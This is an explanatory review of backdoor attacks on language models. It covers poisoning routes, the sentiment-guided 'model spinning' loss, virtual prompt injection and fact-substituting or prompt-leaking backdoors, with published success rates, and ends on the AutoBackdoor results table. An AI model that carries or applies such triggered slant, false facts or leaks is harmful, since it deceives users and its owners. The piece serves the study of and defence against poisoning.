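# Language-model backdoors that falsify summaries, slant generated text or leak private prompts

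## What is a backdoor in a language model, and what changes when the output is free text?

A language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. People use these models to summarise news, answer questions, draft letters and search their own files. A backdoor is misbehaviour that an attacker plants in the model during training. The model works as its owner expects until a trigger, such as a particular word, topic or writing style, appears in the input. It then does what the attacker chose, such as putting a wrong number into a summary, flattering a company or printing instructions that its owner wanted to keep private.

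Attackers plant a backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, by tampering known as poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model directly. According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The first backdoor attack came in 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen.

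Early backdoor research dealt mostly with classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers later adapted backdoor attacks to models that generate text (*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). Many of the field's definitions date from the earlier work on classifiers and fit free text less well than they first appear to.

### The attacker's two aims

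In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small open models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user had suggested the wrong city. In part of the training data, Khilar put a short phrase before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The trained model still corrects a mistaken user, but agrees with whatever the user suggested when the phrase comes before the question.

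Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the usual way to reduce the total error over all the examples, both clean and poisoned. A model that corrects the user except when the phrase is present fits both sets, so training produces roughly that model.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, write the attacker's two aims as a pair of conditions. In slightly simplified notation, let B be the backdoored model, x an ordinary input, y the correct output for it, x′ an input that contains the trigger, and t the output the attacker wants:

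- Normal behaviour on clean inputs: B(x) ≈ y
- Chosen behaviour on triggered inputs: B(x′) = t

Each aim has its own number. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs with the attacker's result) ÷ (all triggered inputs tested)

Clean performance is the model's usual score when no trigger is present, which for a classifier means its accuracy. In Khilar's experiments, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, the same as before the attack. The attacker needs both, because an owner would notice if the model got worse at its job. Omar (2023) concludes in *Backdoor Learning for NLP* that accuracy on ordinary test data cannot reveal a backdoor, because the backdoor is inactive on those data.

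### Where the poison gets in

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a backdoor attack into an injection phase, during training, and an activation phase, when someone uses the finished model. Developers train a language model in stages, so an attacker can inject a backdoor at several points.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains the model on an enormous text collection, much of it scraped from the public web, where anyone can post. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who gets some documents into the scraped text but knows nothing about the model's design or later training. NIST describes a more deliberate method for datasets that publishers distribute as lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve.

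Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, either for one job such as summarising or to follow instructions in general. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, point out that each example in a small set has more influence on the model, which makes this stage a convenient place to insert poisoned data. Developers also tend to get these examples from other people. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, describe an attacker who publishes a dataset that the developer adopts, and another who sells the developer annotation work. Attackers can also poison the human ratings that developers use in post-training, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. *Sequential Data Poisoning* cites work by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoned ratings planted a backdoor. *Trojans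 in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the larger number of training stages as one reason why language models present a larger target than earlier systems did.

An attacker can also publish a finished model that contains a backdoor. Training is expensive, so many developers download a model and adapt it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) class this as a supply-chain attack in *Spinning Language Models*. It gives the attacker far more control than planting a few documents in a web scrape, because the attacker can run the training and test the backdoor before release. Developers who download the model often receive no training data to inspect, and NIST cites research in which the backdoor remained after the downloader fine-tuned the model.

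Attackers can also plant a backdoor through the training software, though this is rarer. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by altering only the code that computes a model's errors. Their attacker never sees the training data or the finished model.

### A wrong label and a plausible summary

Omar reproduces a typical attack on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier labels one scathing review negative with 91% confidence. Inserting a single word that doesn't soften the criticism changes the label to positive with 95% confidence, though any reader can see that the review is still negative. When an input has only one correct label, a backdoor that changes the label must produce an error, and a tester who has the correct labels and the triggered inputs can count the errors.

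A summary has no single right answer. Ten editors would write ten different summaries of the same article, and most of them would do. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built *Spinning Language Models* on this fact. They replace the fixed target t with a test on the output. Call the test g, and let it return 1 if a text serves the attacker and 0 if it does not. The attacker's second aim becomes:

g(B(x′)) = 1

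The attacker's test might check whether a text favours a certain politician. Many texts would pass, so the model can produce one that suits the article it is summarising. The output can then pass the test and still be an acceptable summary, whereas in a classifier the attacker's aim conflicts with the correct answer on triggered inputs.

In an invented example, a ferry company called Tarnbeck Lines takes two of its nine ferries out of service on a Tuesday because inspectors have found cracks in the hulls. A news site feeds an article about this to a summarising model. The site's developer has put a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) before the article, with fifty words of private house rules. The model has a backdoor whose trigger is the company's name.

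The developer probably tested the model with ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, which compares the model's summary with a reference that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two share, ROUGE-2 the pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L the longest run of words that occurs in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. For ROUGE-1, dividing the shared words by the length of the model's summary gives the precision, and dividing them by the length of the reference gives the recall. The usual score combines the two:

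F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Version | Text | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | Tarnbeck Lines withdrew two ferries on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in their hulls. | 1.00 |
| Honest paraphrase | Two Tarnbeck Lines ferries are out of service because inspectors discovered damaged hulls. | 0.44 |
| False fact | Tarnbeck Lines withdrew nine ferries on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in their hulls. | 0.93 |
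| Slant | Tarnbeck Lines put passengers first and withdrew two ferries on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in their hulls. | 0.88 |
| Leaked prompt | The reference sentence, then the fifty words of private house rules | 0.36 |

The false summary shares 13 of its 14 words with the reference and scores twice as high as the accurate paraphrase. *ROUGE-K* (2024) explains that ROUGE compares only the surface form of words and gives every match equal weight, so matching "two" adds no more to the score than matching "in". This one-sentence example exaggerates the gap between paraphrase and reference, but in a longer summary one wrong number would lower the score even less.

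The slanted version is arguably an acceptable summary, since an editor who liked the company could have written it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this kind of attack model spinning. The false version is not acceptable, but readers can only discover that by checking the article. The leak looks nothing like a summary, so any reader would notice it. The attacker therefore has to hide it, either by using a trigger that hardly anyone else will activate or by making sure that nobody else reads the output.

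Free text also makes the attack success rate harder to define. A changed label can count as a success against a classifier, but *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) observes that judging an attack on a summariser means weighing the quality, coherence and context of its output. Evaluators therefore have to choose the test g. For slant, g is typically another model that rates sentiment and makes errors of its own.

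### Who supplies the trigger

Wen and colleagues complain that backdoor research often leaves it unclear who is supposed to activate the backdoor. They separate two cases. In the first, the attacker or an accomplice types the trigger into a public chatbot and reads the reply. In the second, an unsuspecting user activates the backdoor during ordinary work, and neither that user nor the model's owner knows that it exists.

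An attacker who types the trigger can pick a string so odd that nobody will produce it by accident, but a backdoor that relies on an unsuspecting user's input needs a trigger that occurs naturally. *Blind Backdoors* calls a backdoor "semantic" if its trigger is a feature of unaltered inputs, such as a name in an article the attacker never touched. A semantic trigger cannot be too common, however. If the backdoor task contradicts the main task, triggered inputs must be a small part of all inputs, or the model will fail at one task or the other.

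Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction between ordinary and rare trigger strings for agents, which are models that act on a computer as well as write. Their ordinary string is a file path containing a company's name, which the victim's own request supplies. Their rare string never turns up by itself, but an attacker who isn't the user can deliver it by putting it on a web page that an agent later reads. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is the length of the input rather than any particular words, so a conversation can set off the backdoor by going on long enough.

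False facts and slant are mostly useful against unsuspecting users, because an attacker gains little by deceiving himself. Yan and colleagues add that harmless users far outnumber malicious ones, so an attack that works through them has a larger effect on society. At the invented news site, everyone who reads about Tarnbeck Lines gets the slanted summary, no matter who wrote the article.

Leaks are simplest when the attacker is the user, because the secret appears on the attacker's own screen. If an unsuspecting user triggers the leak, the secret appears on that user's screen, and the attacker needs a way to receive it, such as an email or web request that the model can send. Wen and colleagues also tried this, but they present it as a proof of concept rather than a dependable way to steal data.

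### Prompt injection and trigger-free poisoning

The Tarnbeck summary could also go wrong without any poisoning if somebody hid a sentence in the article telling the model to praise the company. This is prompt injection, an attack that places malicious instructions in the input of an unmodified model. NIST explains that it works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The injection is direct if the user types the instructions and indirect if they arrive in a document or web page. In slides for a NIST presentation, Vassilev lists wrong summaries among the possible results of manipulating a model at the time of use, so the output alone may not show whether the attack was poisoning or prompt injection.

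A prompt injection has to be in the input text, where a filter or a careful reader may find it, and deleting it ends the attack. Yan and colleagues call their backdoor "virtual prompt injection" because the poisoned model responds as if someone had added an instruction to the user's request, although no one has. This behavior is stored in the weights, so it persists for later users. A rare trigger on a web page reaches the model in the same way as an indirect prompt injection, but it has no effect on an unmodified model. When Hu and colleagues gave their triggered prompts to models they had trained without poisoned data, the attacker's chosen output never appeared.

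Trigger-free poisoning makes a model misbehave on ordinary inputs. Thota and Nilizadeh study poisoned summarisers that reverse the sentiment of articles, add toxic language, alter names and figures, or skew the description of demographic groups. ROUGE scores barely change, so a developer who checks nothing else will miss this attack, as they would a backdoor. But a developer who checks for the right kind of damage can find it in everyday output, whereas a backdoored model passes the same checks until a test article happens to contain the trigger.

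The distinction between a backdoor and targeted poisoning is less clear when the trigger is a topic. Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that their attack, which activates whenever the user discusses a given subject, is strictly "targeted poisoning". NIST uses that label for a model that summarises wrongly when a query contains a particular phrase, which most of the other authors would call a backdoor. In practice, the distinction depends largely on whether a tester who doesn't know the trigger would run into it. Most testers would set off an attack triggered by politics in general, but hardly any would set off one triggered by a single ferry company.

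## How can a backdoor slant a text that still reads as accurate?

### Why a fixed sentence would fail

Suppose the poisoned model at the invented news site added the same sentence of praise to every summary that mentioned Tarnbeck Lines. The sentence would appear with stories about cracked hulls, a strike and the annual accounts. Readers would soon notice, and the site's developer could find every case with a text search. Earlier backdoors in text-writing models worked roughly this way, with the trigger making the model output a string that the attacker had fixed in advance. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a fixed string is unsuitable for propaganda, which has to fit the story it appears in. They add that propaganda need not be true or even grammatical, since people share articles that they haven't opened.

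An attacker could also train the model on slanted writing. That might work for a famous politician, since many hostile and flattering articles already exist, but not for a new product or a little-known candidate that few people have written about. A summariser also learns from pairs of articles and summaries, so somebody would have to write a flattering summary for every poisoned article. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, an earlier version of the same work, point out that the attacker can't automate this step, because a model that writes flattering summaries is what the attacker is trying to build.

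### How a sentiment model steers the training

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov graded the summariser's writing instead of giving it examples to copy. During training, a second model rates the sentiment of the summariser's output. If the attacker wants praise and the rating is negative, the summariser incurs a penalty, and training adjusts its weights to reduce it. The second model's weights stay fixed. For sentiment, they used a ready-made classifier trained on Yelp customer reviews.

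Connecting the two models is difficult. Training works by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the penalty. At each position, the summariser gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a separate step then picks one. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the picked word the same, so the penalty doesn't change and the calculation gives no indication of how to adjust the weight.

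Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore leave out the picking. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They give the sentiment model an average of these embeddings, weighted by the summariser's probabilities, and call the result a pseudo-word. Say the summariser has to describe what Tarnbeck Lines did with two ferries, and gives "withdrew" a probability of 0.5, "rested" 0.3 and "scrapped" 0.2. The pseudo-word is:

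0.5 × embedding("withdrew") + 0.3 × embedding("rested") + 0.2 × embedding("scrapped")

No such word exists, but the sentiment model can still rate it, and the rating changes smoothly with the probabilities. The calculation might show that making "rested" slightly more probable and "scrapped" slightly less probable would reduce the penalty. After many such adjustments, the language model still chooses among words that fit the article, but it chooses favourable ones more often.

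A penalty for sentiment alone would wreck the summaries, so the full loss (the total penalty that training tries to reduce) has four terms. As before, x is an ordinary article, y its reference summary and x′ the same article with the trigger in it. Let y′ be the reference summary with the trigger name swapped in, z the label the attacker wants, such as "positive", and z̄ the opposite label. Write S for the penalty for summarising badly and T for the penalty for getting the wrong sentiment label:

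loss = α·S(x, y) + (1 − α)·T(x′, z) + (1/c)·[α·S(x′, y′) + (1 − α)·T(x, z̄)]

- S(x, y) trains the model to summarise ordinary articles well.
- T(x′, z) trains it to apply the slant when the trigger is present.
- S(x′, y′) keeps its triggered summaries close to a proper summary.
- T(x, z̄) discourages the slant on ordinary articles by rewarding the opposite one.

The number α sets the trade-off between summary quality and slant, and c gives the last two terms less weight than the first two. The summary y′ is only the old reference with one name changed, so it contains no slant, and the training signal towards praise comes entirely from the sentiment model.

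The attack depends on the last two terms. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed both, the sentiment model rated over 99% of triggered outputs positive, but their ROUGE-1 score fell below 2 out of 100. The summariser had evidently learned to produce text that the classifier rated positive but that was no longer a summary. With both terms at full strength and α set automatically, the attack had almost no effect, with 43.1% of triggered summaries rated positive, compared with 41.2% from an unpoisoned model. Summaries of ordinary articles also became more negative, with only 21.7% rated positive, presumably because the fourth term rewards negative summaries of those articles.

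### What happened to the news summaries

The main experiments used BART, a summarising model with 140 million weights, and about 204,000 BBC news articles with short summaries. One training run took 22 hours on a single graphics card. When the model was trained to add a positive spin, the share of summaries rated positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3% on articles containing the trigger. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. Without the trigger, the same model scored 41.9 and 40.3% of its summaries were rated positive, so the backdoor barely changed its behaviour on ordinary articles.

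Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then replaced the sentiment goal with others. Two used a classifier for toxic language, and another two used a model that judges whether a text supports a given hypothesis, either "success" or "disaster".

| Spin | ROUGE-1 with trigger (original model: 41.7) | Outputs with the wanted label, original model | Outputs with the wanted label, spun model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
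| Positive | 40.2 | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| Negative | 41.2 | 58.8% | 73.6% |
| Toxic | 40.3 | 31.3% | 48.9% |
| Insulting | 38.0 | 8.4% | 21.4% |
| "Success" | 38.8 | 14.6% | 43.4% |
| "Disaster" | 37.8 | 9.3% | 47.6% |

The attack success rate in the last column overstates the backdoor's effect, because many summaries would have had the label the attacker wanted anyway. For the positive spin, the backdoor accounts for the label on about 24 of every 100 summaries. The labels are also doubtful. The toxicity detector flagged 31.3% of an unpoisoned model's BBC summaries, so it is not measuring what most readers would call toxic. And the same classifier was used to guide the training and to count the successes.

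One article in the samples reports that a lion has escaped from a park in South Africa. The positively spun model's summary calls it "a badass lion", and the negatively spun model's summary adds that a lion mauled a woman a week earlier. The "badass" summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 48.5, slightly higher than the 47.6 for the unpoisoned model's summary.

A slanted choice of facts is much harder to spot than a stray adjective. The earlier version of the work includes summaries of an article about two places in Scotland's old shale-mining district. The model describes them as home to some of the most deprived communities in Scotland when the trigger is absent, and as home to some of the country's biggest employers when it is present. Both descriptions could be true, so a reader who saw only the second would have no reason to object.

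Other samples contain factual errors. Without the trigger, one summary says Michelin is buying a tyre-fitting business for "an undisclosed sum"; with the trigger, it gives the price as £1.5 billion, so at least one version is wrong. The backdoor may not have caused the error, since the unpoisoned model also made mistakes, such as putting the lion's park in the wrong part of South Africa. But a loss that rewards sentiment and overlap with a reference doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a spun summary can contain false claims and still read as accurate.

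Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also put this kind of backdoor in GPT-2, an early text generator, which continues a passage instead of summarising an article. The share of positive outputs rose from 48.3% to 94.4%. The slant is far more obvious than in the summaries; the two published samples use the word "fantastic" seven times in total. A source article limits how far a backdoor can slant a summary, which also helps make the slant harder to notice.

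### Where the spin was weak

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that many triggered summaries stayed negative because the article was about something bad and no coherent summary of it could be positive. The spin also depended on where the trigger appeared in the article, which an attacker can't control when relying on a semantic trigger.

Results varied widely with the type of text. On a set of chat dialogues, the share of positive summaries rose from 52.3% to 75.8%. On a large collection from 38 news publishers, it rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7 points, so the attack made the summaries worse while barely changing their sentiment. On patents, the unpoisoned model's summaries were 83.6% positive, while the spun model's were 91.7% positive with the trigger and only 44.3% without it. The fourth term probably caused this drop too. An owner who compared sentiment before and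 after training would see that something had happened to the model, even without knowing the trigger.

The choice of trigger also mattered. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried fifteen, from common names to invented ones. With eight of them, between 62.8% and 70.7% of summaries were positive, and ROUGE-1 fell by 1.5 to 2.4 points. With the other seven, only about 50% were positive, and ROUGE-1 fell by less than one point. The first group contains both popular and rare names, so how common a name is explains little of the difference. It also contains all three invented names, which matters for an attacker who wants to promote a product that nobody has heard of yet.

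The backdoor damaged translations more than summaries. In German-to-English translation, the share of outputs with the chosen sentiment rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, but BLEU, a score based on word sequences shared with a reference translation, fell from 39.4 to 32.1. A translator has much less freedom than a summariser, and in a short text one changed word can alter the meaning. A larger version of BART, with 406 million weights, was no easier to spin, with 61.0% of its triggered summaries being positive.

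Longer training weakened the slant. After the longest run, ROUGE-1 on triggered articles had recovered to 41.8, but only 49% of their summaries were positive, compared with 40% when no trigger was present. The model seems to have lost some of its slant as it kept getting better at matching its unslanted references. This is a trade-off for an attacker, because the version that is hardest to notice also slants its summaries the least.

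### Passing the slant on to other models

An attacker may never touch the model that people end up using. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three ways for the slant to reach it, each starting from the same 41.2% of positive summaries:

- The victim trains a clean model on data that includes summaries written by a spun model. Positive summaries rose to 53.7%.
- The victim downloads a spun general-purpose model and trains it to summarise. They rose to 47.6%.
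- The victim downloads a spun summariser and trains it further on clean news. They rose to 44.8%.

Poisoned data worked best, but it used almost 80,000 summaries from the spun model, about 28% of the combined training set. Few attackers could supply that many. The other two routes need only one download, but their effects were smaller, at 6.4 and 3.6 percentage points.

Developers now often train one model on text that another has written, so a slant could spread between models. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested this with several common backdoors in Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. When the poisoned model answered ordinary training questions, less than 0.5% of its answers contained the attacker's content, because hardly any of the questions concerned the poisoned subject (at most 0.24% in the datasets they checked). This doesn't contradict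 the earlier result, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov deliberately put the trigger into the articles before asking for summaries.

Liang and colleagues then designed poison that does spread, by attaching the attacker's message to unrelated training answers. The message appeared in more than half of the generated text in many of their tests. However, the first model often responded to its trigger less reliably, and a message that keeps appearing in unrelated answers loses much of the secrecy that makes a backdoor useful. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) also examines how poison passes from a "teacher" model to a "student" that learns from its answers. Its attacker uses 25 to 50 poisoned samples, at most 0.5% of the training set, mostly to slip advertisements for an invented organisation into the answers. In another test case, which involves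 no praise or blame, the model sets children's poems in particular regions of the United States, whatever the user asked for.

### Virtual prompt injection

By 2023, commercial language models could write slanted answers on almost any subject, so an attacker no longer needed a sentiment model or control over training. In Yan and colleagues' virtual prompt injection, the attacker only adds examples to the data for instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests.

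The attacker picks a topic and a hidden instruction, such as to describe Joe Biden negatively. The attacker attaches the instruction to questions about the topic, has a commercial model answer them, and keeps only the questions and the slanted answers. The poisoned data doesn't state the topic or the instruction, so the victim's model has to learn from the examples alone when to answer as if the instruction were there.

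Yan and colleagues poisoned the training data of Alpaca, an assistant model with 7 billion weights, by replacing 520 (1%) of its 52,000 examples. They then asked the model 200 new questions on each topic. They used ChatGPT to judge the sentiment of the answers and GPT-4 to rate their quality out of 10.

| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, clean model openly told to be negative | Negative answers, backdoored model | Quality on the topic, clean and backdoored |
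|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 7.3 and 5.3 |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% | 7.0 and 4.4 |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 7.4 and 6.4 |

The backdoor slanted Alpaca more than a plain request did, because Alpaca was not very good at following the request. The commercial model that wrote the poisoned answers gave negative answers about Biden 44% of the time when told to, and the backdoored Alpaca nearly matched that rate. Quality on general questions hardly changed, at 5.0 compared with 5.1, and the backdoor had little effect on answers about comparable topics.

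Much less poison had most of the same effect. With 52 poisoned examples, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. Adding more than 520 examples did not increase the share. Some of the test questions ask for a plain fact, such as which president Biden served under, or for a list of his achievements, and a negative answer to these would be a bad one. This limits the slant much as sad news limits how cheerful a summary can be. The poison also had to be about the topic. When the hidden instruction shaped the answers to randomly chosen training questions instead, only 10.5% of the answers about Biden turned negative.

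GPT-4 marked the slanted answers about Biden down by two points, so a capable judge could tell that something was wrong with them. It marked the commercial model down by about as much when that model followed the instruction openly, which suggests that the slant itself caused the loss, rather than clumsy poisoning. But when Yan and colleagues read the answers, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources. An ordinary user with no neutral answer for comparison would probably find it even harder to spot.

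The researchers suggest that OpenAI was the easiest target because the original training text contained little about it, whereas people have argued about abortion for decades. This would fit the success of the invented names in the spinning experiments. The results for praise fit this explanation less well. Positive answers rose most for abortion, from 35.5% to 73%, although the other two topics started above 80% and had little room to rise.

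### Results from newer models

Newer models can be slanted more heavily than Alpaca was, though the published figures exaggerate the difference. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Some of these give hostile answers whenever a user discusses one famous businessman. With the strongest backdoor at each model size, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative, compared with 0% to 3% of answers to inputs that didn't concern him.

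This may not be a large advance on 44.5%, because most of the training sets in ToxScreen were 10% poison, ten times the share that Yan and colleagues used, and a different model judged answers to different questions about a different man. The judge also rated only hostility, so the scores don't show whether the answers were still good. In one sample, the model answers a question about factories by discussing the owner's "erratic management style", which a reader might take for opinion or find suspicious.

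*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence that stronger models are easier to slant, because its experiments used similar amounts of poison to those of Yan and colleagues. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's models on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were answers about Biden in the manner of a hostile television commentator. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for bias. When Yan and colleagues attacked the older GPT-3.5, only 29% of its answers about Biden became negative. But the two scores aren't on the same scale, and the new test questions were all about Biden, so the results don't show whether the models also became hostile to other subjects. This kind of slant may not require an attacker, since Bowen and colleagues also describe a developer who collects unbalanced news by accident.

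A model's size alone is a poor guide to how easily it can be poisoned. Across 24 open models, Bowen and colleagues found that larger ones generally learned bad behaviour from poisoned data faster, with Google's Gemma 2 series as the exception. Yan and colleagues saw little difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and Hughes and colleagues found no clear trend. When they used planted words or a changed writing style to turn the model's general tone negative, the best attack reached 83% on the smallest model and only 8% on the largest, although the same large model reached 100% on the businessman.

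Other high figures come from easier tests. Liang and colleagues report 98% for virtual prompt injection with a negative slant on Llama 3, more than twice what Yan and colleagues measured with Biden as the topic. Liang and colleagues built their attacks with a benchmark that Li, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize in *AutoBackdoor* for mostly asking for short, predictable outputs. Producing a stock negative reply is much easier than slanting a new answer each time.

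The share of poisoned data may explain most of the disagreement between studies of biased recommendations. Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data with ordinary methods, and their model made the attacker's recommendation at most 5.3% of the time. Li and colleagues poisoned 20%, and three models of similar size made the attacker's recommendation 94% to 96% of the time.

A name can also be a broader trigger than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to drop its refusals when a prompt mentioned Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama could also trigger this behaviour, in up to 97% of cases. They didn't report the same test for slanted answers. If a slant spreads in this way, an attack on one politician would also slant what the model writes about his rivals, making the attack less useful to the attacker and easier for others to discover by accident.

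## How can a backdoor put false facts into summaries and answers?

The spun summary that gave the price of Michelin's purchase as £1.5 billion probably contained an accidental error. An attacker may also want the model to produce false facts, such as a wrong death toll or a bankruptcy that never happened.

### From a fixed sentence to a false belief

Suppose an attacker wants to damage Tarnbeck Lines, the invented ferry company. A backdoored model could falsify what it writes in three ways:

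- It could make a fixed false statement. Whenever the company's name appears, the model writes the same sentence saying that Tarnbeck Lines is bankrupt, either in place of the summary or attached to it.
- It could carry out a factual substitution. The model summarises each article properly except for one detail, so two withdrawn ferries become nine. In the next article it might change a date.
- It could write as if it held a false belief. A user who asks for the timetable learns that the ferries have stopped running, and one who asks for examples of failed shipping companies finds Tarnbeck Lines on the list.

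A fixed statement is the easiest to learn, because the target t in the attacker's condition B(x′) = t is the same text for every article. In a factual substitution the target changes with the article. If y is a correct summary and y* is the same summary with one fact changed, the attacker wants:

B(x′) ≈ y*

To falsify a summary, the model has to find a suitable fact, replace it with a believable wrong one and leave the rest unchanged. An experimenter therefore has to check both that the false fact is there and that the rest is right, since a summary that is wrong throughout could also contain the false fact. A backdoor that implants a false belief must instead make that belief appear in answers to questions quite unlike those in the poisoned data.

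### Replacing the whole summary

Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023), in *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, tested whether a backdoor could make a model replace its summary with a fixed statement. They fine-tuned T5-small, a small text-to-text model, to summarise about 19,000 legislative bills or 57,000 BBC news articles. In 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples, they inserted a trigger on an unrelated subject and replaced the summary with the same two sentences of medical text. The trigger made up about 4% of an average document. They counted an attack as successful if the model's output scored above 80 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 against the medical text, meaning the model had reproduced it almost word for word.

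| Position of the trigger | Bills, 1% poison | Bills, 10% poison | News, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Whole, at a random position | 3.8% | 65.8% | 97.2% |
| In pieces, at random positions | 26.5% | 91.5% | 97.7% |

A 1% poisoning rate is only about 190 bills or 570 news articles. ROUGE-1 for summaries of ordinary bills fell only slightly, from 54.6 to 53.7, when the trigger was at the start of the poisoned bills. For ordinary news it fell further, from 32.6 to 29.8, but it fell about as much with 10% poison, so the amount of poison doesn't seem to explain the loss.

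The trigger's position strongly affected the attack's success on bills. When the whole trigger was inserted at a random position, the success rate stayed at about two-thirds, even after the poisoning rate was raised from 5% to 10%. Summarising models often process only the first part of a long document, so some triggers may have been in the part that was cut off.

Jiang and colleagues also poisoned the text generator GPT-2, which took more poison. The model's continuations of Wikipedia text contained on average only 3.6% of the planted medical terms with 5% poison and the trigger at the start, but 98.8% with 10% poison and the trigger at a random position. The training method also mattered. To save computing resources, some developers use prefix-tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers. With this method, 1% poison had no effect on news text,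 but 5% worked almost every time.

The experiment shows that a small amount of poisoned data can give an attacker control of a summariser's entire output. However, two sentences about a complication of cancer treatment wouldn't fool anyone who had asked for a summary of a hotel fire. The medical text is also accurate, and is wrong only as a summary of the fire. Jiang and colleagues mention that an attacker could change a few key words instead, but they didn't test this.

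### Adding planted content to a finished task

Readers are more likely to believe a planted statement if it comes with the summary they asked for. In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of output by model editing, which changes a model's weights directly. Researchers developed the technique to update single facts without retraining the whole model.

Model editing relies on the idea that part of each layer in a language model works like a lookup table. The text so far produces a list of numbers, called a key. The layer multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W, and the result, called a value, influences which words come next. To plant a backdoor, the attacker looks for a new matrix Ŵ that makes this total as small as possible:

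Σ ‖Ŵk − v‖² over existing pairs + Σ ‖Ŵk − v‖² over new pairs

In each pair, k is a key and v is the value that should go with it. The first sum grows if the edit disturbs what the model already does, and the second grows if the trigger fails to call up the planted content. A computer can solve this problem directly, without a long training run. Qiu and colleagues needed at most 30 examples and less than 500 seconds. But the attacker needs the model's weights, so this method suits someone who publishes a finished model.

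Qiu and colleagues tested two chat models with 7 billion weights each, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, on about a thousand inputs per task. The tasks included summarising news from CNN and the Daily Mail and answering factual questions. They report a high attack success rate across the tasks and say that the triggered models still completed the tasks while adding the planted content. Using more examples raised the success rate only slightly, and they take this to mean that a few examples are enough to link the trigger to the content.

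The success rate is the share of outputs that contain the planted content. A keyword search checked the outputs first, GPT-4 then judged those that failed the search, and people reviewed those that still failed. Because the later checks covered only apparent failures, they could raise the rate but not lower it. The rate also doesn't depend on whether the rest of the summary is accurate.

The trigger in *MEGen* is a word in the instruction, such as the request to summarise, not in the article, which makes it awkward to use against a news site. If the site's standing instruction contained the word, every summary would include the planted content and the editors would soon notice, but without the word the backdoor would never activate. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in the published version of *MEGen* that earlier work on yes-or-no tasks led people to underestimate backdoors. That is a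 fair point about text generation in general, but their edit gives every poisoned example for a task the same target, so it is closer to a fixed statement than to a substitution that suits each article.

### A fast-food chain becomes an AI company

*AutoBackdoor* comes closer to teaching a model a false fact. Li and colleagues used a language-model agent to choose a natural-sounding trigger phrase, write the poisoned examples and reject the clumsy ones. They mixed the remaining examples with 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned three open models on the mixture. The models learned to claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company when a question about the AI industry contained the trigger. The table gives the share of triggered answers they counted as successes.

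| Model | 10 poisoned examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 25.49% | 90.20% | 95.33% | 98.33% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 60.78% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 13.11% | 23.33% | 43.73% | 63.14% |

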